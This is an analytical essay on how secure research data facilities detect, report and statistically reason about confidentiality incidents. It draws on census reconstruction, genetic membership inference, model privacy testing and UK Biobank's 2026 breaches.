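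Bureau staff reconstructed a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted, giving block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. About 46% of these records matched a confidential record exactly, and 71% matched if the age could differ by a year. The staff also matched the reconstructed records to commercial files that contained names, which attached a name to 45% of the population. They checked these names against the confidential records and found that 38% were correct, so they had identified about 17% of the population, or 52 million people.

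Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study population data at the University of Minnesota, objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. In a block with a hundred residents, a made-up person of random age and sex will often match somebody by chance. In their simulation, made-up people matched a resident a little more than half the time. When they also gave each made-up person the most common race and ethnicity in the block, about two-fifths matched a resident on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that the experiment had not demonstrated a credible threat.

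The Bureau's fullest reply came from John Abowd, its former chief scientist, and colleagues in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). Using 34 published tables, they reconstructed people's census records, with ages grouped into bands. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an outsider could verify that the reconstruction was perfect, because only one set of records fits the tables. This rules out chance as an explanation. In those blocks, 3.4 million people had a unique combination of characteristics and did not share their block's most common race and ethnicity. The reconstruction got race and ethnicity right for 95% of these people, while a guess based on their neighbours would be wrong for all of them.

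Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the 46% figure proved little by itself, and the Bureau should have reported a comparison with chance from the start. But the reply answers their main objection, at least for the people it covers, who make up about 1% of the population. Someone would already need to know a person's block, age and sex to learn their race and ethnicity. That is a disclosure under American census law, though it reveals far less than publishing everyone's form would. For the 2020 census, the Bureau added carefully measured random noise to nearly all of its detailed tables.

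The experiment tested public tables, not results that researchers took out of a secure facility. Census tables cover everyone, use the same definitions for every block and fit together exactly. Research results usually come from scattered samples with different definitions, and many are regression coefficients, so reconstruction should be much harder. But facilities release a lot of results. Researchers took 250,000 files out of Statistics Denmark in 2022, for example. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on a facility's accumulated releases.

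### Aggregate genetic data

Genetic studies publish unusually many numbers about the same people. A typical study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, and reports how common each of several hundred thousand genetic variants is in each group. Until 2008, most researchers thought these averages were safe to put online, since each one described hundreds or thousands of people.

That year Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's genetic data could tell whether that person was in the group. If 30% of the general population carry a variant and 30.1% of the patients do, a carrier is very slightly more likely to be among the patients. One variant provides almost no evidence, but combining hundreds of thousands of them can give a confident answer. The researchers had been working on a forensic problem, and their method could detect one person's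 DNA in a physical mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total.

Identifying someone as a member of the patient group reveals that they have the disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded within weeks by removing such averages from its public database and requiring researchers to apply for them. In 2018, after a decade of restrictions, it made most of them public again because it judged the risk low and the scientific value high. It kept the restrictions for studies that their institutions consider especially sensitive.

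The later decision seems reasonable for large studies, because the attacker must already have the person's genetic data and each participant affects the average less as the group grows. UK Biobank asks that websites displaying genetic summaries include at least 100 participants in each cell. That protects people better than a minimum of ten, but 100 is still a small group for Homer's method if a reader can collect hundreds of thousands of variants for the same 100 people.

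### Trained models as results

A trained AI model is also a statistical result, but a checker cannot read its weights like a table. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that facilities had no mature process for checking models, and that the manual checks they used were probably "not fit for purpose".

The most common test of a model's privacy is membership inference, which, like Homer's method, tries to determine whether a person's record was in the data. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which stroke patients will have a second stroke. For one woman who did have a second stroke, the model predicts a 98% chance, but for similar patients outside the training data it predicts about 80%. An outsider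 who already has her details could reasonably suspect that she was in the training data, and therefore that she has had a stroke.

Some models disclose confidential data far more directly. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up the most similar past patients, so the model file contains their records, and exporting it means exporting microdata. Support vector machines, another common type, also normally keep some of the training records.

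GRAIMATTER, a British project that reported in 2022, worked out how facilities might check models before releasing them. It recommended that researchers discuss a model with the facility before training it, and that someone run simulated attacks on the finished model. It also developed software that steers researchers away from risky settings. Green and colleagues' summary of GRAIMATTER and SACRO reports that specialists mostly agree about which models are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but that most models probably lie in between, where the answer is "it depends". One factor is what happens to the model after release. If a facility keeps the model on its own server, it can limit and monitor the questions people ask, but someone with a copy can ask as many as they like.

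More recent tests suggest that the risk varies greatly. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on language models with up to a billion parameters, trained on web text. Under realistic conditions, the attack correctly distinguished texts used in training from other texts less than 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many decisions about individual texts were so unstable that they were no better than guessing.

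That is mildly reassuring for large models that see each text about once. It is much less informative about a small medical model trained repeatedly on 2,000 patients, which has more opportunity to memorise each of them. A low average can also hide a few people with very unusual records, who are usually the easiest to detect.

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee fears that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' records, and it wants an expedited review of the risk. It offers no test or example, so its concern is only a hypothesis about UK Biobank's data. Still, the ONS's simple ban on exporting model files looks sensible until facilities have a check they trust, even though it also blocks some harmless models.

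### Worst cases and operational evidence

The census reconstruction and Homer's method both show what a skilled person could do. Ritchie thinks planners have relied too much on such demonstrations, and makes three objections to planning around the worst case.

Ritchie's first objection is that the supposed worst case is usually just the worst case somebody can model. Real disasters are too peculiar to plan for, so an office that claims to have protected against the worst is promising too much. Ritchie also denies that protection against a serious attack automatically covers lesser ones. Complicated password rules may stop a determined hacker, but they lead ordinary users to reuse passwords. Finally, planning for extremes leads to too much protection, and the public loses research as a result. Ritchie would rather plan around the mistakes and shortcuts that actually occur in facilities.

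The last objection applies quite well to the NIH's decision. The agency restricted useful data for ten years because of an attack that required the victim's genetic data, then largely reversed the decision. The first objection also applies to the census experiment, which assumed an attacker with enormous computing power and a strong motive to learn people's ages.

Operational evidence covers only the events that somebody noticed. If a researcher exports a page of microdata, staff can find the file. But if a neighbour works out a pupil's result by subtracting one published table from another, the facility has no log of it, and the pupil may never learn that anyone knows. The facility's records would look the same whether this had happened a hundred times or never. "Very few problems" is therefore good evidence about researchers' behaviour but weak evidence about what readers have worked out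 from approved results.

The worst case isn't a good guide either, since nobody may ever have wanted to try an attack that works in a paper. A facility could learn more by attacking its own releases. It already has the microdata, and it should have a record of every result it approved. It could search a few years of approved tables for pairs that differ by one or two people, then check how many of those people a reader could have recognised. The Census Bureau did something similar with its public tables without first having to catch an intruder.

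## How incidents are found and made public

The public learns of an incident only if several people act in turn. Suppose a researcher working from home gets an odd result, photographs ten rows of de-identified records on her screen, and sends the picture to her supervisor, who has no permission to see the records. Somebody must notice, facility staff must class it as a breach and tell their managers, the managers must tell a regulator, and the facility or the regulator must publish what happened.

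### Where an incident can drop out

The photograph will probably go no further than the researcher's supervisor, and neither of them is likely to think there is anything to report. The facility's computers can record that the researcher opened the file, which she had permission to do, but not that she photographed the screen with her phone. Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, call this a "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher gets round a security measure to make work easier. They partly blame needless restrictions, which wear out people's patience with security.

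If one of them does mention it, staff have to decide how to classify it. The UK Statistics Authority accredits facilities that give researchers access to government records under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Its *Data Capability Guidance* (2022) lists copying data onto a notepad as a major incident, so a photograph should count as major too. Analysis outside a project's approved scope counts as minor if nobody has released results from it.

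The same guidance defines a near miss as an incident prevented by luck rather than by an established control. The Authority gives the example of a staff member who, while clearing a result, realises that the researcher should never have received some of the variables. A disclosive table that a checker sends back is not a near miss, because an established control caught it. But facilities can choose their own categories and severity scales, so another facility might log the photograph as a minor lapse in procedure.

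Reports can also stall inside an organisation. UK Biobank's full board heard about the April 2026 listings a week after its staff did. The Oversight Committee now wants board members to be told within 24 hours, and UK Biobank has promised to carry out all the committee's recommendations (BioNews, 2026). At a university, a head of department may prefer to deal with the photograph quietly if reporting it could end everyone's access.

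The managers may then have no legal duty to tell the data protection regulator, because the law exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. Ten rows without names that one supervisor saw and deleted would probably qualify. The body that accredits the facility could still class the same photograph as a major incident.

Telling a regulator doesn't make an incident public either. UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office three days after the tip-off. Over the next two weeks it also told the government, the Charity Commission, a research ethics committee and the Human Tissue Authority. But the public learned of the incident from a minister's statement in Parliament.

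The careless postings on code sites took about four years to become widely known. Until the Guardian reported them, outsiders were most likely to notice them by reading GitHub's takedown notices. medConfidential complained that UK Biobank's statement on its website left out the repeated publication of hospital data.

### What each method can find

Three examples are useful for comparing how incidents are discovered: someone photographs a screen, someone shares an account, and a reader works out confidential information from statistics but tells nobody.

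| Method | Documented case | Photographed screen | Shared account | Silent statistical disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output checks | Statistics Denmark's retrained staff found four exports of microdata in early 2023 | No | No | Can spot the risk if checkers compare releases |
| Activity logs | UK Biobank began reviewing its logs only after the tip-off | No | Sometimes | No |
| Audits | NHS England's 2025 audit of UK Biobank listed findings but rated the risk low | Rarely | Sometimes | Can spot the risk if auditors test old releases |
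| Web monitoring | UK Biobank's scans found participant data on code sites | Only if someone posts it | Only if someone advertises it | No |
| Self-reports | An American institution found that it had submitted a withdrawn participant's data | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Tip-offs | An anonymous researcher told UK Biobank about a listing | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Journalists | The Guardian reported the exposures on code sites | Only with a source | Only with a source | Can show that it is possible |
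| Information requests | Stats NZ released a table of breaches | Only if staff recorded it | Only if staff recorded it | No |

A program that checks logs for shared accounts can raise an alert if one account is active in Leeds and Madrid on the same morning. It can't detect a student using the login of a colleague at the next desk, because the log looks the same as if the colleague had done the work.

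Logs also help only once somebody reads them. After the listings appeared, UK Biobank had to obtain archived logs from the company that runs its platform, and these went back only to mid-2024. UK Biobank learned about the two borrowed accounts from the hospitals, not from the logs.

Only a person can notice that a researcher has photographed the screen. Staff in a supervised safe room may see the phone, but when the researcher works at home, the facility depends on her, her supervisor or someone who later receives the picture to report it. A facility that allows home working therefore gives up its best chance of noticing this kind of breach.

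Silent statistical disclosure is even harder to find, because even the person who caused it may not know about it. The economist whose two tables exposed one pupil had followed every rule, so she had no breach to report, and an information request would find nothing because nobody had recorded the disclosure. Comparing past releases would show which pupils could be identified, but not whether anyone had identified them.

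Investigating one incident can uncover others. UK Biobank found two of the three listings while it was investigating the first. The UK Statistics Authority suggests that facilities record whether an incident was discovered through another investigation, a report from inside, a report from outside, a sample audit or automated monitoring.

American experience with genetic data suggests that finding incidents depends heavily on people reporting them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers download genetic records. Congress's audit office, GAO, asked how NIH had discovered the violations it confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024, which included compromised servers, access by unapproved users and research outside the approved purpose. NIH had learned of them all through researchers' progress updates, self-reports and whistleblowers. It had no procedures for monitoring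 compliance comprehensively, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites GAO's recommendation that it develop some.

A secure facility has logs and output checks, which NIH lacks for copies of data that researchers have downloaded. But if a researcher working at home photographs the screen, the facility is little better able than NIH to detect it.

Outsiders sometimes see a weakness before anyone reports an incident. medConfidential's *Good TREs Work 2025* (2025) argued that UK Biobank's platform could not provide safe outputs or safe settings, a year before the listings appeared. But it rated safety "unclear" at seven of the eight regional NHS facilities it assessed, adding "possibly no" for one of them. It also notes that privately owned facilities may fall outside freedom of information law, in which case a request like the one that produced New Zealand's table would get no answer.

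### Who must be told, and how soon

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, an organisation responsible for personal data must tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must keep an internal record of every breach but has no general duty to make breaches public.

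The 72 hours for reporting a breach start when the organisation becomes aware of it, so a facility that never looks for breaches can't miss the deadline. UK Biobank met the deadline in April 2026 even though it did not know how long the records had been outside its platform.

De-identified records can still fall under these rules, and UK Biobank notified the regulator about the records on sale. But removing names makes the risk look smaller, which affects whether the organisation must report the breach and whether it must warn anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to report only high-risk breaches to regulators, within 96 hours. Under that rule, more leaks of de-identified records would probably go unreported.

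The GDPR also protects people, not companies. A facility that released a table revealing a paper manufacturer's turnover might break statistical law and its promise to the firm, but it would not normally have to notify the data protection regulator. Near misses don't have to be reported either, because no breach has happened.

Accreditation under the Digital Economy Act adds a fairly weak reporting duty. Under the 2022 guidance, a facility must give the UK Statistics Authority information on confirmed breaches and near misses within two weeks of being asked. It must also report significant departures from a project's approved conditions. The Authority judges the facility on how quickly it provides the information, not the number of incidents, which at least avoids rewarding a low count. The Authority may publish combined figures from these returns, but the performance figures that facilities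 must publish cover waiting times and complaints, not incidents.

In the United States, the duty to report a breach depends on who holds the data. Under the health privacy law HIPAA, hospitals and insurers must tell patients about a breach of their identifiable records within 60 days. If the breach affects at least 500 people, they must also tell the federal health department within that time, and the department publishes a list of these breaches. Records that meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification are exempt. Federal agencies, including the Census Bureau, must tell Congress about a major security incident within seven days.

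NIH sets a much shorter deadline for developers who work with its controlled genetic data. They must report a violation or unauthorised release within 24 hours of learning of it and follow up within three business days, according to COGR (2024), an association of American research institutions.

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in the UK and EU | The regulator, unless risk is unlikely, and the people affected if risk is high | 72 hours for the regulator | No general duty |
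| Digital Economy Act guidance, 2022 | The UK Statistics Authority, when it asks | Two weeks | Optional, in combined form |
| HIPAA | Patients, and the health department | 60 days for patients and for large breaches | The department lists breaches affecting 500 or more |
| Federal security law | Congress, for major incidents | Seven days | No general duty |
| NIH terms for developers | NIH | 24 hours | NIH publishes statistics and summaries |

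NIH comes closest to keeping a public incident register. Its web page *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* covers breaches of its rules for genetic data, and its *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists 38 cases from 2007 to mid-2018. For each case, NIH describes what happened, what it expected under its policy and how it responded. In one case, which involved a participant who had withdrawn, 49 approved users had already downloaded the data. NIH confirmed that they had destroyed their copies and every analysis based on them.

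Readers can learn a lot from an entry like that without learning who the participant was. They can also see how far one mistake can spread when researchers hold their own copies.

### Why facilities publish so little

Publishing an incident mostly hurts the organisation that publishes it. Its data suppliers may hesitate to provide the next dataset, and the facility depends on their data. After the listings, UK Biobank had to inform the English, Scottish and Welsh bodies that supply its health records, and it later needed suppliers' approval to reopen its platform.

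The other worry is public trust. Arenas and colleagues warn that if sensitive data isn't protected, the whole research community can lose its social licence, meaning society's consent to the use of personal data. If they are right, every facility has an interest in the others' security. But each also has a reason not to report its own incidents, because a facility that reports five looks worse than one that has found none.

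British accreditation rules have sometimes added to that pressure. The March 2018 version of the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) listed "a reported or suspected data breach" among the grounds for suspending or withdrawing accreditation. A facility that searched harder and reported more would have given the Authority more grounds to act against it. The Authority took a better view in its 2022 guidance, writing that a mature facility may still have incidents but identifies and deals with them quickly. It added that a facility with little ability to find minor incidents would be badly prepared for a serious one.

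There are good reasons to keep some things confidential. The 2018 code allows organisations to withhold information about their data and safeguards when publishing it would do more harm than good, for instance by weakening security. Announcing the Xianyu listings while they were still up could have sent buyers to them. Even medConfidential, which wants far more openness, blacked out part of its March 2026 criticism until UK Biobank had fixed the problem described there.

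This argument justifies delaying publication by days or weeks, but not withholding it permanently. Arenas and colleagues tell designers to assume that attackers already know what data an institution holds and how it protects them. On that assumption, a thief would gain almost nothing from learning how many accounts were borrowed last year. Facilities can protect researchers' privacy by leaving their names out of what is published.

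The best evidence on how people react to openness comes from UK Biobank, which had little choice about being open. UK Biobank and the government agreed not to tell participants anything until the minister had spoken. According to the Oversight Committee, this timing was the main cause of participants' dissatisfaction. Those who learned from the media experienced what the committee calls a "trust shock", and the tone of their messages improved after UK Biobank wrote to them directly. The committee describes the improvement as measurable but gives no figures.

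By 22 May, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals after sending participants a personal letter admitting a serious failure. That is about as many as the 166 that followed earlier press reports about Chinese researchers using the data, and more than the 31 that followed reports about insurance companies.

That should partly reassure organisations that fear mass withdrawals, but another 109 people had asked about withdrawing and not yet decided. medConfidential says participants must email for a form and give an identification number that UK Biobank probably sent them 20 years ago, so some unhappy people may have given up. The participants had also volunteered to help medical research. People whose tax and school records are held in a national statistics facility never volunteered and usually can't withdraw, so they would have to show a loss of trust in some other way, such as refusing to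 answer surveys.

On balance, the evidence favours telling people about incidents early. It is too limited to show that publishing every minor incident would raise trust. The stronger argument for publishing them all is that other facilities could learn from the mistakes.

### Proposals for reporting in common

Facilities already share warnings informally. Some of the Xianyu listings also mentioned the China Kadoorie Biobank, the Finnish study FinnGen and the American programme All of Us, so UK Biobank told all three. A facility that had the same weakness but wasn't mentioned in the listings would have had to wait for news reports.

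Britain has about 100 secure environments for health data and no mandatory standards for them, according to HDR UK. SATRE, a common standard for such facilities, already covers incident records. SATRE's *National Safe Haven* (2026), an assessment of a Scottish facility, matches the standard to the Digital Economy Act's security controls. Those controls require a facility to record near misses as well as incidents and to use what it learns to prevent more. But other facilities don't see these records.

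The accreditation rules proposed in the UK Statistics Authority's 2026 consultation, *Digital Economy Act 2017*, would go further by requiring accredited facilities to tell the Authority about any actual or suspected security breach "without undue delay". Facilities would also have to disclose relevant past incidents, including those that led to no action by a regulator. The Authority would also treat commercially sensitive information as needing protection, so the reporting duty could cover the paper manufacturer, which the GDPR does not. The Authority set a deadline of 23 October 2026 for responses.

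The proposal also makes it less risky for a facility to report a breach. In March 2018, a reported or suspected breach was listed among the grounds for withdrawing a facility's accreditation, but the proposal no longer includes it. The Authority could still act against a facility that broke data protection law, obstructed an audit or brought the scheme into disrepute. The last ground is worryingly vague, since an incident may bring the scheme into disrepute only because somebody published it.

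These changes would let one body see incidents across many facilities, but they would not create a public register. Facilities would have to publish their procedures for handling incidents, but not the incidents themselves. The scheme covers non-health data, so UK Biobank's platform would remain outside it. The Authority is also not fully independent of the facilities that would report to it, because its executive office, the ONS, runs one of the largest.

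A public register would need little new paperwork. The UK Statistics Authority already recommends that facilities record when an incident happened, when they learned of it, how they detected it and whether any data left. It could publish those four facts each year without names, much as NIH does with violations. The gap between the two dates would be especially useful because it would show how long incidents had gone unnoticed.

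## What a low number of known incidents can prove

Suppose a facility has given 1,000 researchers access at a time for 20 years, or 20,000 researcher-years, and knows of no incident. The true rate of incidents can't be very high, because a high rate would almost certainly have produced one that somebody noticed. But it could still be above zero, since rare events can take a long time to turn up.

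### The upper limit on the rate

Statisticians can use a clean record to calculate how high the incident rate could plausibly be. Let *r* be the chance of an incident in one researcher-year. The chance of no incidents in *n* researcher-years is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, which is called the 95% upper limit. At that rate, the facility would have about three incidents on average in *n* researcher-years. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in a drug trial.

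For 20,000 researcher-years, the limit is 1.5 incidents per 10,000 researcher-years. The figures for this facility are hypothetical. With one known incident, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3.

All this assumes that the facility knows about every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions whenever a study finds no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied for how long. The number *n* measures only the second. If a facility detects and publishes only a share *q* of its incidents, the chance of a known incident in one researcher-year is *q* times *r*. The limit on *r* therefore rises to 3/(*qn*).

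| Share of incidents that become known (*q*) | Upper limit per 10,000 researcher-years | Expected incidents in 20,000 researcher-years at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 3 |
| Half | 3 | 6 |
| One in 10 | 15 | 30 |
| One in 100 | 150 | 300 |

The last column is 3/*q*, so it is the same for a facility of any size. A larger facility with a clean record can claim a lower rate per researcher, but it can't rule out 30 unknown incidents if only a tenth of incidents become known.

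*REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* describes how English health researchers made this kind of correction when planning a survey of Covid-19 infections. They assumed that swabs people took themselves would detect 65% of infections. If all 476 tests in an area came back negative, they could exclude an infection rate above 1.2%. With a perfect test, they could have excluded anything above about 0.8%, a slightly more cautious limit than the rule of three gives. They had a basis for assuming 65%, because swabs taken in clinics detected about 70%.

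Research facilities would mostly have to guess how many incidents go undetected. *In defence of Scientific Use Files* (Magder, Ritchie and colleagues, 2025) says there is limited opportunity to detect researchers who ignore the rules, whether they download data or use a secure facility. Data services have the right to inspect the computers of people who download files, but they don't usually make random checks.

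Drug safety specialists have a rough way to correct for missing reports. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating a calculation with the number of known cases multiplied by up to ten. This would help a facility with five known incidents, but multiplying doesn't change a count of zero, so a facility with no known incidents has to adjust the limit instead.

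The share of incidents that are discovered also varies by type. UK Biobank's daily scans may now find nearly every participant file on a public code site, but almost nobody would find out if someone photographed a screen. A facility should calculate a separate limit for each type of incident, because a single limit hides this difference.

Some contracts further reduce the share of incidents that become known. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) point out in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that IPUMS International, which distributes census microdata from many countries, forbids users to allege that they have identified anyone. The rule may discourage users from trying to identify their neighbours, but it also discourages honest users from reporting that doing so was easy. Jarmin and colleagues reject the argument that there have been "no breaches so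 far" as often demonstrably false. Many of them worked for the US Census Bureau, which was defending its new privacy protections at the time. They acknowledge that the Bureau investigates suspected breaches but generally doesn't confirm them in public.

### What to divide by

The same events can produce very different rates. The table below shows this for UK Biobank's exposures on code sites, using the takedown notices that Luc Rocher counted under the name Cynddl. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) gives the totals for researchers and publications.

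| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 170 developers named in notices | More than 22,000 researchers | Under 0.8% |
| 197 code repositories | More than 18,000 publications | About 1% |
| 110 notices | More than 4,000 projects with downloads | Under 3% |
| More than 400,000 people in one exposed file | 500,000 participants | Over 80% |

All four are rough, but none is wrong. A university deciding whom to train needs the rate per researcher, while a participant cares more about the last row.

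A clean record is also stronger evidence when it covers more users. Magder and colleagues report that between 2020 and 2025, one long-running British study had 17,295 users of its ordinary download and 216 users of its most detailed version, which is available only in a secure facility. If neither group had a known incident, and every incident would have become known, the limit would be about 0.02% of users for the download and 1.4% for the facility. The facility's clean record would be much weaker evidence because so few people had used it.

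A difference in detection rates could cancel out that advantage. If the facility noticed 80% of its incidents and the data service noticed only 1% of its incidents involving downloads, both limits would be about 1.7%. These detection rates are invented, but they show why nobody can rank the two arrangements by their known incidents alone.

UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) puts re-identification at "<1 in 500,000 over a period of 14 years", with participants as the denominator. The numerator is zero because UK Biobank knows of no participant who was identified without their cooperation. Even if UK Biobank would have heard of every case, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 500,000, or about 1 in 167,000. If it would have heard of only one case in a hundred, the upper limit would be about 1 in 1,700.

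Participants are the wrong denominator, which is a larger problem that adjusting the limit doesn't fix. Re-identifying someone normally requires an attempt, and nobody knows how many people have tried. If nobody had ever searched the files for a particular person, the count of re-identifications would be zero even if every search would have succeeded. Dividing by participant-years instead would have made UK Biobank's rate look about 14 times lower without adding any evidence.

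The Guardian's test was an actual attempt and it succeeded, but the committee's count excludes it because the volunteer cooperated. One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 5%, and a newspaper has less reason to report a failure. The test is still better evidence of how hard re-identification is than the committee's count, which covers half a million people whom possibly nobody tried to re-identify. A participant therefore can't use the committee's figure to estimate her own risk.

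### Linked incidents and rare disasters

The rule of three assumes that incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate. Neither assumption quite holds for researchers. People in the same department share supervisors, habits and sometimes passwords, so if one breaks a rule, the others may well be breaking it too.

Vets face the same problem when they sample herds, because ten cows from one farm provide less information about a disease than one cow from each of ten farms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a correction called the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of animals sampled per group and ρ measures how alike they are, with 0 meaning no more alike than animals from different groups. If the 20,000 researcher-years came in groups of ten with a ρ of 0.2, a value invented for illustration, the design effect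 would be 2.8. The record would then be equivalent to about 7,100 independent researcher-years, and the upper limit would rise from 1.5 to 4.2 per 10,000. This adjustment is rough for such rare events.

Discoveries also come in groups. One anonymous email led UK Biobank to three listings, and the publicity prompted a second informant to write about the training company MUMDATA. If incidents always came to light in threes, a clean record would show only that there were at most 3/*q* groups, or 9/*q* incidents. With one group in ten becoming known, the facility could have had up to 90 incidents, compared with 30 if each came to light independently.

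Once somebody discovers a group of related incidents, the count can also mislead by making an old weakness look like a sudden collapse in security. Three incidents listed in one month were all possible because the platform had lacked an output check since it opened.

The rate also changes over time. Better search tools and AI agents make it easier to identify people, so the early years of a long record may make the later ones look safer than they are.

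An average rate also doesn't measure how much damage each incident does. Suppose a facility's safeguards are weak enough that, on average, someone steals records on 500,000 people once every 20 years. That averages 25,000 people a year, which is a terrible record, but the facility would still have about a 60% chance of going a given decade without such a theft. Its managers could then honestly report ten years without a serious incident.

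### Crediting the right safeguard

Data holders usually put their most sensitive records behind their strongest safeguards, and they tend to reserve secure facilities for experienced researchers. A lower rate of mistakes in a facility may therefore be due to its users' experience, while a serious incident there could do more harm because the records are more detailed. Directly comparing a facility's incident history with that of data held under weaker safeguards could make the facility look better or worse than it is.

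A drop in known incidents after a file moves from download to a secure facility wouldn't prove that the facility prevents disclosure. Magder and colleagues report that research use falls dramatically after such moves, so known incidents would probably fall even if the remaining users were just as careless as before.

Crediting one safeguard among several is even harder. Ritchie recommends managing safeguards as a portfolio, but if nothing goes wrong, the whole portfolio gets the credit. The training may have worked, output checking alone may have prevented disclosure, or nobody may have tried to steal anything.

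Multiplying the strengths of separate safeguards can overstate how much protection they give together. Suppose that vetting, training and a contract would each stop nine out of ten people from misusing the data. If they worked independently, only one person in a thousand would get past all three. But someone using a borrowed login avoids all three, because the facility never vetted them, trained them or signed a contract with them.

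Failed attempts are more informative than a clean record. Each time a checker stops a page of microdata from leaving, the facility learns that output checking caught a mistake that training hadn't prevented. A facility that counts these refusals has some evidence about both safeguards, even if no incident becomes public.

### What long experience can rule out

Ritchie's strongest argument from experience is against the old belief that researchers will steal valuable data if they can. Suppose one researcher in a hundred stole records each year. Over 20,000 researcher-years, there would be 200 thefts. Even if only one theft in 50 became known, the facility should have heard of about four, with less than a 2% chance of hearing of none. A clean record of that length is therefore good evidence against the belief, even if detection is very poor.

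The same reasoning works for harms that are hard to keep quiet, such as blackmail or an employer openly using leaked records. If half of such cases would become public, a clean record over 20,000 researcher-years puts an upper limit on the rate of 3 per 10,000 researcher-years. If 20 similar facilities each had the same record, the limit would fall to 1.5 per 100,000. That much experience should count as evidence even though it can't prove the risk is zero.

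But if one researcher in a thousand stole records each year, and one theft in 50 became known, the facility would have about a two-in-three chance of having no known thefts after 20 had occurred. A long record with few known incidents is therefore good evidence that theft isn't routine and that conspicuous harm is rare. It is much weaker evidence about occasional theft, and almost none about readers who quietly work out a neighbour's details from published tables.

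Ritchie also says that many statistics offices moved researchers to home working during the pandemic while keeping security very high. It is easy to verify that research continued, but the claim about security is harder to check when researchers work unsupervised. Magder and colleagues, who include Ritchie, admit that their evidence for researchers' good intentions is "largely anecdotal or informal". This is a significant concession because they argue for wider access.

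### Tests that would give better evidence

A facility can measure part of its detection share by planting test files. A cooperating researcher would submit ordinary logs and tables with made-up records hidden in them, without warning the checkers. If the checkers caught all 30 planted files, the rule of three would put the share they miss below about 10%. For incidents of that kind, *q* would be at least 0.9, and the limit for 20,000 researcher-years would be about 1.7 per 10,000, instead of the 15 per 10,000 that follows from guessing that one incident in ten is detected. The test would cost little and put no real person's data at risk, but it would not measure how often photographed screens are detected.

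Authorised attacks test how well safeguards withstand someone trying to defeat them. Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016), in *End User Licence to Open Government Data*, simulated an attack on two British social surveys available only under licence. They tried to identify people by combining the survey records with information from several websites and data that anyone could buy. They concluded that such an attack would be possible if the files became openly available, and recommended similar tests before any decision to publish data about people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Reidentification Studies* (2019) also describes "motivated intruder" studies as useful before a release.

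The Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables went furthest. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) compares such exercises to the penetration tests that organisations use to find weaknesses in their computer security. The attack disproved, for the 2010 census, statistics offices' half-century-old assumption that tables reveal less than the records behind them. The Bureau's team used only 34 of the 180 sets of published tables and didn't try to reconstruct households, so a real attacker might have done better.

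The Bureau's staff also tested different protections against the attack. The noise added in 2020 defended against it. The alternatives, such as hiding more cells or swapping more records between areas, either failed to protect people or made the figures too inaccurate for drawing voting districts. This comparison is much better evidence for one safeguard than a clean record is, because the census data stayed the same while the protection changed. But the staff were judging their own system, so it would be worth having outsiders repeat the test.

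Test results can go out of date. According to the National Academies, Philip Leclerc, who worked on the census attack, said the 38% rate of correct names in its earlier version was several orders of magnitude higher than in previous studies of this kind. Chance matches may account for some of the difference, but a facility that relied on a reassuring test from the 1990s would still have been relying on a result based on the search tools and public data of that time.

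Random audits would help estimate how many released results are disclosive. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019), by Ritchie and Smith, acknowledges that nobody knows how well the guidelines for checking research results manage risk in practice. A facility could draw 300 released results at random and have specialists search them for disclosures, including by comparing them with earlier releases. If the specialists found none, the upper limit on the share of disclosive results would be 1%. For an office that releases 250,000 files a year, as Statistics Denmark does, that could still be 2,500 disclosive files, so a large office would need a bigger sample.

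To estimate how many institutions kept copies of downloaded data, auditors have to choose institutions at random. UK Biobank's committee recommended "risk-based" audits of old downloads, which start with the institutions most likely to have kept copies. That is the best way to recover copies, but it doesn't show how common they are elsewhere. Auditing even 100 more institutions, chosen at random, would let UK Biobank estimate how common copies are across all institutions.

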